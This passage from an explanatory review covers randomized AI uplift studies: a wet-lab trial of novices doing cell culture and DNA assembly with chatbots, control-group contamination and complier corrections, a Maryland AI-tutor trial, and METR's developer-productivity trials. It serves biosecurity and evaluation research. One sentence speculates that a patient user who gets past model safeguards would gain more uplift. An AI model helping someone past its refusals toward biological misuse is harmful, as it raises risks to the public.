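The mix of models is harder to interpret. GPT-5 became available to the AI arm on day 28 of the 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, long after most participants had settled on their methods. This was realistic, because real users also switch when a better model appears, and the comparison between the arms remained fair. But the result is best described as the effect of having the leading chatbots of summer 2025, rather than the effect of any particular model. It gives almost no information about Opus 4.1, which participants could use for less than a week.

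The participants were probably more able than a random group of novices. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100. People who scored higher were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but AI did not seem to help them more or less than it helped the others. This suggests that the choice of participants raised success in both arms without changing the uplift much, though the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference in uplift between higher and lower scorers.

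Nobody has measured the sizes of these errors, so their net effect can't be calculated. The researcher writing for METR also says it is unknown whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. The direction probably depends on the person. The trial more likely underestimates the effect for someone patient who practises with AI, adopts better tools and gets past the safeguards, because that person would benefit from nearly every condition marked "too low" and avoid the main one marked "too high". It may well overestimate the effect for someone who gives up after a few refusals.

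### Hands-on skill

Novices gained far more from AI on the computer tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* than they did in the wet-lab trial. One explanation is that bench work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills and intuitions that people have but find hard to write down or teach. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skill, including muscle memory, comes from hands-on mentorship and cannot be learned even by reading the entire internet. If so, a novice could still fail even if the model answered every question correctly.

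*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes, by contrast, that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is some evidence against this for ordinary novices with two months, but it's a weak test of what a highly motivated person could do with more time.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, adapting a method to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.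 Jia and colleagues consider only the harder skills a serious barrier. They note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. This shows how common basic skills are, but it is weaker evidence of how easily someone could learn them alone, because most of those graduates had teachers.

The trial provides better evidence on that point. Its participants had no teacher, yet 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, a task people traditionally learn from a mentor. The AI arm did better. Lack of hands-on skill therefore didn't stop most participants at this task, and AI may have helped them acquire it. But both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People probably learn a delicate job better by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

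Hands-on skill also explains the pattern across tasks poorly. If it were the whole explanation, AI should have helped least in cell culture and most in the computer-based parts of DNA assembly.

### Weak elicitation

Perhaps the models had the right answers and participants failed to get them. Use of the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The finding that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image also fits this explanation, because a photograph of a failed experiment can contain information that a novice would not know to describe. But the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, so the true share may be lower if some participants sent images only to Claude.

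If elicitation was the main problem, people who used the AI more should have done better. The cell culture results showed no clear sign of this. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploading images, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). People with more experience of AI before the trial did not gain more from it either.

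These findings are weak evidence against the elicitation explanation. The intervals are wide, and participants chose how much to use the AI. A participant whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which would hide a real benefit. The amount of text also doesn't measure the quality of the questions. A future trial could test the explanation directly by randomly giving half of its AI arm several weeks of coaching.

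Over the eight weeks, participants in the AI arm came to think the AI was helping them less than they had believed in week two, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. The AI arm's disappointment could reflect poor questions or poor answers. The conversation transcripts can be used to distinguish between the two, and they contain many poor answers.

### Wrong advice and the 2026 reanalysis

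The original researchers had already noticed that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND took a closer look at one decision within DNA assembly. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces to join and which method to use. The decision requires no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to be good at it.

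In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had ordered other pieces along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces people had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

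| AI arm, DNA assembly | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Reached the bench step with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the recount, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed had an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable one. The original figures were four and 44. After the recount, planning errors, which better advice might have prevented, were therefore more common than failures with a workable plan.

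The 41% is still an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and nobody knows how many of the other 31 would have succeeded with a correct plan. With only 29 people, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 26% to 59%. Because the analysis uses each person's last attempt, someone who started with a good plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a bad one would count as a planning failure, although the first problem was manual.

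A wrong plan also doesn't prove that the AI gave wrong advice. A participant might have left out information the model needed, misunderstood a correct answer or ignored it. Incorrect advice was frequent in the transcripts, so it is a plausible cause of many of the errors. But the 29 and the 41% describe only the AI arm, so they cannot show whether AI improved or worsened people's choices.

Even with these reservations, wrong advice explains the reversal between tasks better than lack of hands-on skill does. The AI arm was ahead in cell culture, where the models gave usable instructions, but not in DNA assembly, where they often gave bad advice. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to produce what they needed.

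### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement could matter more for novices, because the quality of a model's help then depends less on whether the user knows what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

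That prediction is reasonable, but nobody tested it by randomly assigning new participants to use the 2026 models and measuring how many succeeded. A better answer to one question doesn't show whether a novice would have believed it, followed it correctly and recovered from the next mistake. The choice of decision also involves some hindsight, because the old models are known to have failed at it. Newer models could hardly look worse there, and they may make different mistakes elsewhere.

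Other tests of 2026 models suggest that such mistakes remain. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to the point where the laboratory had to decide its next step. Across 20 such decisions, the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two-fifths of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

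These decisions were probably harder than most of those in the novice trial. The criteria also reflected what each laboratory actually did, so a sensible alternative could score badly. The weakness still matters, because inexperienced people need help choosing what to try after a failure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a related reason why benchmarks can mislead. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas many benchmarks use images and charts that scientists selected for publication.

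By a rough estimate, better advice might have doubled the AI arm's success rate at DNA assembly in the 2025 trial. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the rate from 16% to 32%. If the number completing all three core tasks had also doubled, eight of the 77 people with AI would have completed them, compared with five of the 76 without. That difference would still be well within the range of chance, so a repeat of the trial with newer models but the same number of people could easily miss an improvement of this size.

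## Choosing the comparison group and keeping AI out of it

Anyone who repeats the wet-lab trial with newer models will have to decide what the control arm may use. In the 2025 trial, it could use the internet but not AI. Researchers could keep that rule, also take away the internet, allow ordinary search, including its AI answers, or give the control arm the chatbots of 2025. Uplift is the difference between the two arms' results, so this choice can change it as much as a better model would.

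Suppose 25% of people succeed at some task with a new model. The table gives invented success rates for four possible control arms, the uplift measured against each, and roughly how many people per arm a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting that uplift.

| The control arm has | Success rate | Uplift | People per arm | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5% | 20 points | 50 | What does the model add to unaided ability? |
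| Internet without AI | 10% | 15 points | 100 | What does it add to what the internet offered before AI? |
| Ordinary search, with AI answers | 14% | 11 points | 200 | What does someone gain by moving from a search engine to the model? |
| An older model | 22% | 3 points | 3,100 | What would releasing this model add to what people already have? |

Few real settings outside an exam hall resemble the first row. A government deciding on a single release mostly needs the comparison in the last row, which is the kind Reflection made between Beam and Kimi K3. But that comparison is expensive, and it can mislead when repeated. If five successive releases each raise the success rate by three points, five small trials will probably all show no detectable effect, even though the total increase is 15 points.

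In a Cambridge trial, whether an AI tutor appeared to raise or lower students' stress depended on the comparison group. According to News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026), researchers gave 149 students aged 16 to 18 some very hard maths problems and randomly assigned each student a human tutor, an AI tutor or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 32% of the search group and 5.8% of the human tutor group. With only about 50 students per group, though, chance could explain the difference between the AI and search groups.

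A control group may also lack other parts of the treatment besides the AI. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where some pupils used the Khan Academy maths programme with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. According to Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material*, the comparison pupils had other digital maths programmes and small-group teaching. The Khan Academy pupils made faster progress, but the researchers doubted that the AI was responsible, because pupils used Khanmigo on only about a third of the days they worked in the programme. That comparison can help a school choose between whole programmes. To isolate the effect of the AI, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave their control group the same kind of practice software without the AI.

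### The AI-free internet

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers who wanted an AI-free control arm only had to give participants a browser. Now they also have to switch off the search engine's AI features, block chatbots, and disable the assistants in word processors and browsers. Even then, some of the web pages participants read will contain AI-written text.

Few people now work without AI. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people who take part in online studies through the platform Prolific, and about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. They are probably keener on AI than the public, but they are also the kind of people who volunteer for uplift studies.

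Taking AI away from a regular user is different from studying someone who never had it. A programmer who has relied on an assistant for two years may have forgotten how to do some tasks alone and may need weeks to relearn them. A short trial whose control group works without AI would then overstate what AI adds to the abilities people had before it existed. Some people also refuse to join such a group, which changes who is in the study.

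An AI-free arm is still worth keeping because it helps researchers compare results across studies and years. Paskov and colleagues distinguish a study's control condition, which is used to measure the effect, from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing effects across studies or years. Ordinary search results change every few months, so an uplift of 11 points over "search" in 2025 may mean something very different from the same uplift in 2027. An AI-free internet changes much more slowly. If the budget allows three arms, a team could use the tools people currently have as the main control and the AI-free internet as the baseline. With only two arms, the decision the study is meant to inform should determine the control. The report should state exactly what participants in the control group could use, including whether AI answers appeared in their search results.

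Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that the field should agree on standard control bundles for common settings such as academic research and professional services. This would make studies easier to compare, as long as someone kept the bundles up to date.

### Two kinds of leak

Whatever the rule is, some of the control arm will probably get help from AI. Researchers can often correct for contamination, such as a control student opening ChatGPT at home, because it leaves a trace that someone could in principle find, and she might admit it if asked. They usually can't correct for spillover, where the help reaches her through someone else. If a flatmate in the AI arm explains to her what ChatGPT said, nobody has broken a rule, and she may not know where the idea came from.

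Spillover can occur even when no information passes between the groups. If the students with AI stop queuing for the teacher's help, the students without it get more of the teacher's time. This improves the comparison group's results, so the experiment underestimates the benefit of AI.

### How often control participants use AI

One of the better estimates of AI use in a control group comes from Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults solve a business problem online, some with an AI assistant and some without. They estimate that 13% of the control group used AI anyway. They had direct evidence for 6% and guessed the other 7% from abrupt changes in the text, but some of those people may have pasted in a draft they had written themselves.

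In the wet-lab trial, where participants worked in supervised rooms, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI.

Sehgal and colleagues found a much lower rate in online research generally. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and matched them to 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the people had used it for at least one. Earlier estimates, mostly from single studies, ranged from 0% to 35%.

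The 1% figure is a poor guide to AI use in an uplift trial. Most online studies are short and ask for opinions or simple judgments, so a chatbot isn't much use. People used ChatGPT more often in tasks that were longer or paid more, and uplift trials are usually longer and better paid. They also set tasks where researchers have reason to think AI will help. In addition, Sehgal and colleagues had no histories from other chatbots, though three-quarters of the people they studied used another one more than once a month.

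### Why bonuses encourage cheating

A control participant's temptation to cheat depends on the size of the bonus, B, on how much AI raises their chance of success, g, and on what cheating costs them, k, including guilt and the risk of losing their pay. Cheating is worthwhile if

B × g > k

If AI raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, a control participant who cheats by using it gains an average of $10 when the bonus is $50 and $100 when it is $500. The temptation also grows with how much AI improves the chance of success, so contamination will tend to be worst in the trials where AI helps most.

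The Argentine experiment offered up to 25,000 pesos (about $18), more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for a task designed to take 20 minutes. Given that payment, 13% is fairly low.

Online, k is often close to zero. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with a payment decision where the participant had used ChatGPT despite instructions not to use AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all 60. Several of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought researchers should design incentives that reward compliance instead of relying only on catching cheats. For example, a team could pay the bonus only to people who succeed and have no sign of AI in their usage logs. That would raise k without lowering B, so participants would still have a reason to work hard.

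### Correcting for take-up

Some people in the AI arm may not use the AI, and some in the control arm may use it anyway. Comparing the arms as assigned, whether or not people used AI, gives the intention-to-treat effect. This is the right figure for a firm deciding whether to offer a tool, because some of its staff will ignore the tool too. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the intention-to-treat effect is typically smaller than the effect on those who use the tool, because people who don't adopt it dilute the result.

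To get from one effect to the other, divide participants by what they would do in each arm:

| Type of person | Share of participants | Contribution to the difference between the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in either arm | c | None |
| Uses AI in neither arm | 1 − t | None |
| Uses AI only if assigned to it (a complier) | t − c | (t − c) × average effect on these people |

People who behave the same way in both arms get the same results in both, so they add nothing to the difference. This leaves

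intention-to-treat effect = (t − c) × complier effect

The economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin set out the conditions for this in 1996:

- Chance alone decides who is in which arm.
- Assignment affects a person's result only by changing whether they use AI.
- One person's assignment or use doesn't affect anyone else's result.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using AI only if assigned to go without it.
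- Assignment makes at least some people use AI who otherwise wouldn't, so t is larger than c.

Suppose 90% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm use AI, and AI raises compliers' chance of success by 20 percentage points. The expected difference between the arms is then (0.9 − 0.3) × 20 = 12 points. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so this trial needs (20/12)², or about 2.8 times, as many people as a trial in which everyone complied. If only 60% of the AI arm used AI, the expected difference would be 6 points and the trial would need about 11 times as many people.

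Dividing 12 by 0.6 recovers the 20 points but also widens the margin of error. If the margin was 10 points either way, it becomes about 17. Researchers who expect contamination therefore have to allow for it when they choose the sample size.

In the Argentine experiment, AI use differed between the arms by 70 to 71 percentage points. People with less education gained 1.24 standard deviations from access to the assistant. If the difference in use was similar for that group, dividing the gain by 0.7 would raise it to about 1.8. Cruces and colleagues treat the uncorrected estimate as conservative.

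The formula also treats use as all or nothing, but real use is often partial. Of the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found help from ChatGPT, 40% contained a single exchange. If the 30% of controls who use AI get only half the benefit, the trial will show 15 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 25, which is too high. Undetected use makes the estimate too low. If those controls get the full benefit but the researchers detect only half of them, the estimate will be 12 divided by 0.75, or 16.

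The complier effect has a further problem in misuse studies, because it leaves out control participants who break the rules to win a bonus. At least in their willingness to break rules, these participants resemble real attackers more than obedient participants do. Nobody knows whether AI would help them more or less than it helps compliers.

### Why the formula fails under spillover

Suppose AI still adds 20 points for each user, but non-users pick up tips from users that are worth five points. With t at 0.9 and c at 0.3, AI adds 18.5 points to the average in the AI arm (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) and 9.5 points in the control arm (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5). The measured difference is therefore nine points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 15, which is the advantage of using AI over only getting tips from people who use it.

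If the tips raised the chance of success by the full 20 points, the trial would show no difference, even though AI had raised everyone's chance by 20 points. Perfect usage logs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they record who used AI, not who benefited from it.

### The University of Maryland trial

A trial at the University of Maryland applied the formula in a realistic setting. The university had built an AI tutor on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that answered students' questions using materials their instructors selected. The provost asked for a trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested it on 2,379 students in the autumn of 2025. They randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses, making the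 assignments within sets of identical or similar courses.

Grades were lower in the courses with the tutor. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a gap of 4.12 points on a 100-point scale among the 1,353 students whose courses had a direct counterpart in the other arm. For the whole sample, the gap was 2.88 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. In the same-course comparison, recorded participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower with the tutor.

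But few students used the tutor. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account, puts the share at about 15%. Playtech gives 14.63%, counting anyone who used the tutor at least once, and adds that about 40% of those students had only one session.

If no one in the control courses could use the tutor, t − c is 0.1463. Dividing 4.12 by that gives a loss of about 28 points per user, enough to take a student from 85 to 57. It is very hard to believe that a study assistant caused a loss this large among people who mostly opened it once or a few times. The fall in participation would be more than six standard deviations per user, which is absurd. Take-up may have been higher in the same-course comparison than overall, but even if it was twice as high, the loss would be about 14 points per user.

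At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong, or chance played a large part. The most doubtful assumption is that access affects results only through use. University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* states that the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor but did not use it. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggested that offering the tutor may have led students to use other chatbots by signalling that AI was acceptable. Students in both arms had access to ChatGPT and Gemini.

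This could have happened, but it would need a large change in behaviour. If taking up an outside chatbot lowers a student's score by 10 points, the share of students who do so would have to be 41 percentage points higher in the courses with the tutor to lower the average by 4.12 points. A smaller difference could be enough if the signal also made existing users rely more heavily on their chatbots.

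Instructors may have changed their behaviour too. They chose the tutor's materials and could adjust their teaching to the questions students asked it, and some may have put less effort into other parts of the course. Chance is also a more likely explanation than one would expect with 2,379 students, because only 30 people taught them. A few strict markers in one arm could explain part of the gap in grades, and a few instructors who set fewer online activities could explain part of the gap in participation.

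None of this invalidates the comparison as assigned. The university wanted to know what would happen if it added the tutor to courses whose students already had ChatGPT, and students in both arms had ChatGPT access. The result is a reason not to offer the tutor everywhere in the same form, but it is not an estimate of the tutor's effect on students who use it.

The same kind of calculation gives a believable answer for the Tennessee trial. Assignment to Khan Academy raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the estimate for a full year of active participation is 0.14. Many more pupils used what they were assigned than in Maryland, so the correction only doubled the effect instead of multiplying it by seven. But the Tennessee figure covers the whole maths programme, so it doesn't show what the AI tutor contributed.

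### Keeping AI out, and what it costs

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested most of the following remedies. None of them solves the problem completely, and several make the study less like the target setting.

| Remedy | What gets past it | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-down laptops | A phone | People lose their own files, software and habits |
| Blocking AI sites on the network | Mobile data and AI sites that nobody thought to block | Everyone has to work on the premises |
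| Separate rooms, sites or schedules | Messages and meetings after hours | People who would normally talk to each other can't |
| Amnesty questions, which let people admit rule-breaking without penalty | Forgetting and lying | Almost none |
| Usage logs and screen recordings | Any device the researchers don't control | People may behave differently when watched |
| Assigning whole groups | Contact between groups | Little, but the study needs many more people |

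Locked laptops and network blocks work best for a task that takes an afternoon. Researchers can collect phones at the door and seat the study arms apart, and little realism is lost if people in the target setting also work alone for a few hours. In a longer project, these measures don't stop participants from using AI in the evenings. In the wet-lab trial, researchers banned homework as a compromise.

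If there are only two sites, one with AI and one without, the effect of a better manager at the first looks like an effect of the AI. Running the arms at different times has the same weakness, because the later arm may get a newer model or an easier month.

Amnesty questions take little effort, and almost every study should ask them, but the answers will probably be too low. About 11% of the Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study, and asking in a way that hid individual answers raised the estimate only to 14%. If 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of weekly users have used it on a study at least once, the true share could be over 40%. This figure is rough because the 68% comes from people who averaged about 1,750 submissions each, which gave them many chances to use it. Some people may forget a single question they put to a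 chatbot a year ago, in which case asking on the last day of a study should work better.

Dropping control participants who admit to using AI, as some of the interviewees proposed, can bias the estimate of uplift. Suppose a fifth of participants are ambitious people who would use AI in either arm. Without AI, they succeed 40% of the time and everyone else succeeds 20% of the time, and AI adds 20 points for everybody. The AI arm's success rate is then 44%. If the researchers drop the cheats, the control arm's rate is 20% and the apparent uplift is 24 points, which is too high because they removed the ambitious people from only one arm. If they keep everyone, the control arm's rate is 28% and the difference is 16 points. Dividing that by 0.8, the share of participants who use AI only when assigned to it, gives the correct uplift of 20 points.

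Researchers can safely exclude people likely to cheat before random assignment, because this removes them from both arms. Excluding them could be effective, since 5% of the workers in Sehgal and colleagues' data accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. But nobody has shown how to identify such people in advance, and removing them leaves a sample that is more obedient than the target group.

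For the devices they cover, logs are more reliable than participants' admissions of AI use. Researchers need logs in the AI arm too, because t matters as much as c in the formula. Automatic detection of AI-written text is of limited use. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, while about half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or exact answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logs and screen recordings, and suggests a placeholder interface for the control arm, which would make the two arms' working conditions more alike.

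McCaslin and colleagues want published uplift studies to describe their measures against contamination. Estimates of t and c would be even more useful, because readers could then do the division themselves and check whether the result is plausible.

### Assigning whole groups

The main remedy for spillover is to assign everyone in a class, team or office to the same arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises matching the unit of assignment to how influence spreads. If colleagues share tips within teams but rarely between them, researchers should assign whole teams.

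The cost is a larger sample. Members of a group resemble each other and share a teacher or manager, so the twentieth person in a class provides less new information than the first person in another class. For groups of m people, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two people in the same group. With 20 people per group and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A trial that would otherwise need 200 people per arm needs 580, or 29 groups in each arm.

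The Maryland trial had about 79 students per instructor. If the correlation there was also 0.1, the factor was nearly nine, and the 2,379 students provided about as much information as 270 students assigned individually. Matching similar courses would have recovered some of the lost precision.

A trial with one group per arm cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other differences between the groups, however many people they contain. CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes a comparison of two economics classes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one encouraged to use AI and the other banned from it. Students in the AI class were more satisfied and got similar grades. Both classes had the same lectures and exams, but livelier students or a better time of day could have produced the difference in satisfaction.

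When contamination is the only concern, assigning groups often requires more participants than assigning individuals. In the example with t at 0.9 and c at 0.3, contamination and incomplete take-up multiplied the required sample by 2.8. Even if assigning groups of 20 stopped all use of AI in the control arm, the factor would be 3.6, because a tenth of the AI arm would still not use the AI (2.9 ÷ 0.9²). Assigning individuals, measuring their use and applying the formula would therefore take a smaller sample. Group assignment justifies the larger sample when people are likely to help each other, because the formula can't correct for that.

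Researchers who don't know how much spillover to expect can measure it by giving AI to nobody in some groups, to a randomly chosen half of the people in others, and to everyone in the rest. People without AI in the mixed groups differ from people in the AI-free groups only in having colleagues who use it, so the gap between their results is an estimate of the spillover. This design needs even more groups, so it is realistic for a large employer or a school district but hardly for a laboratory trial that costs nearly $2 million with 153 people.

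## When participants will not work without AI

Every method of keeping AI out of a control group depends on participants agreeing to work without it. METR has run two randomized trials with experienced programmers, and by the second, many were no longer willing to work without AI.

Both trials randomized tasks instead of people. Developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, as in the crossover designs described earlier.

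### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on well-known open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features that took two hours on average, and another developer usually reviewed the result before it became part of the project. Participants chose the order of their tasks. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any AI tool or none, though most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

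This is much closer to ordinary work than the small, self-contained exercises of most laboratory experiments on programming. Becker and colleagues also measured how long developers took on tasks the developers had defined in advance, so writing extra lines of code did not count as extra output. Field experiments often count lines of code or completed changes instead, and AI can raise those counts without more work getting done. When these developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take.

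Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

The 19% is adjusted for difficulty, using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take. Without the adjustment the gap was 34%, because slightly harder tasks were randomly assigned to the AI condition. The adjustment seems reasonable, since forecasts and actual times correlated at about 0.6, but its size shows how much chance can affect the result with 246 tasks.

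Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers build up over years. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Critics objected that these conditions suited AI badly and that many participants were new to the tools. The first objection is right, and it limits the result to experienced maintainers of big, mature projects. METR itself warns that people starting small new projects might see a large speedup. The second objection is weaker. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed that group by a similar amount, and the others did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Both comparisons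 are imprecise, however, because the study had only 16 developers.

One participant, who writes as Domenic, maintains jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser. Domenic also doubts that inexperience explains the slowdown. Domenic did 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. The AI agents ignored the project's style, got stuck on trivial errors and wrote code from outdated training data on web standards instead of following the current text. Domenic found repetitive jobs more engaging with AI, which may help explain why the work felt faster than it was.

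Domenic's account also shows two ways the trial was less realistic than it looks. Participants recorded their screens, and Domenic stayed focused because he knew someone would watch. If AI helps partly by keeping people going on dull jobs, recording will hide that benefit, because it keeps them going even without AI. Developers also had to break long jobs into pieces of two hours or less. Domenic did his one at a time, though Becker and colleagues report that some developers worked on several at once. By July 2025, when the results came out, Domenic would have used newer agents to run all nine of his AI tasks in parallel.

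The slowdown is therefore a finding about the tools of early 2025, most of them older than the general release of Claude Code.

### The late-2025 trial

METR started its second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before. The 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, which went some way towards answering the critics. METR (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, gives the results:

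| Developers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, ten returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and METR considers the data too unreliable to show how large the speedup is. METR thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with developers.

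The main reason to distrust the trial is that some people and tasks were missing from it. A growing share of developers told METR that they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. These developers probably expect the most from AI. The early-2025 trial had paid $150 an hour, so the lower rate may also have discouraged people. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the trial can't separate the two effects because pay and expectations changed at the same time.

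Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Developers could do this because METR let them choose their own tasks, which had also made the early-2025 trial realistic. Laboratory participants can't leave out tasks this way because their exercises are assigned.

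### How much withheld tasks can hide

Suppose AI saves 70% of the time on 30% of a developer's work and 5% on the rest, with the shares measured by how long the work would take without AI. The true saving is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5%

If the developer withholds a share w of the high-saving work, the trial will instead show

(0.3 × (1 − w) × 70% + 0.7 × 5%) ÷ (0.3 × (1 − w) + 0.7)

| Share of high-saving work withheld | Saving the trial shows |
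|---|---|
| None | 24.5% |
| Half | 16.5% |
| All | 5% |

The comparison is still internally valid for the tasks that remain, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Developers who refuse to take part also bias the average if AI helps them more than it helps the others.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. In the early-2025 trial, their belief about AI's average effect was wrong by about 40 percentage points. If they judge individual tasks equally poorly, the tasks they withhold may be no more suited to AI than the tasks they submit, in which case the estimate would be roughly right.

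There is weak evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. But TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the gap larger, so chance could explain the difference.

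TFD also tried a rough correction, which assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. This gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high value and doesn't present the result as a best guess. Half may be too much, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. On the other hand, if the missing tasks are mostly 20-hour jobs that AI finishes in two, the savings on the remaining tasks are a poor guide to the savings on the missing ones.

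It would be better to have developers log every job they do during the trial, including those they withhold, and forecast how long each would take by hand. In the example with half of the high-saving work withheld, the trial covers 85% of the work, and savings on that work contribute 14 percentage points to the total. AI could save anywhere from none to all of the time on the remaining 15%, so the true overall saving lies in a wide range, between 14% and 29%.

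### Unfinished tasks and parallel agents

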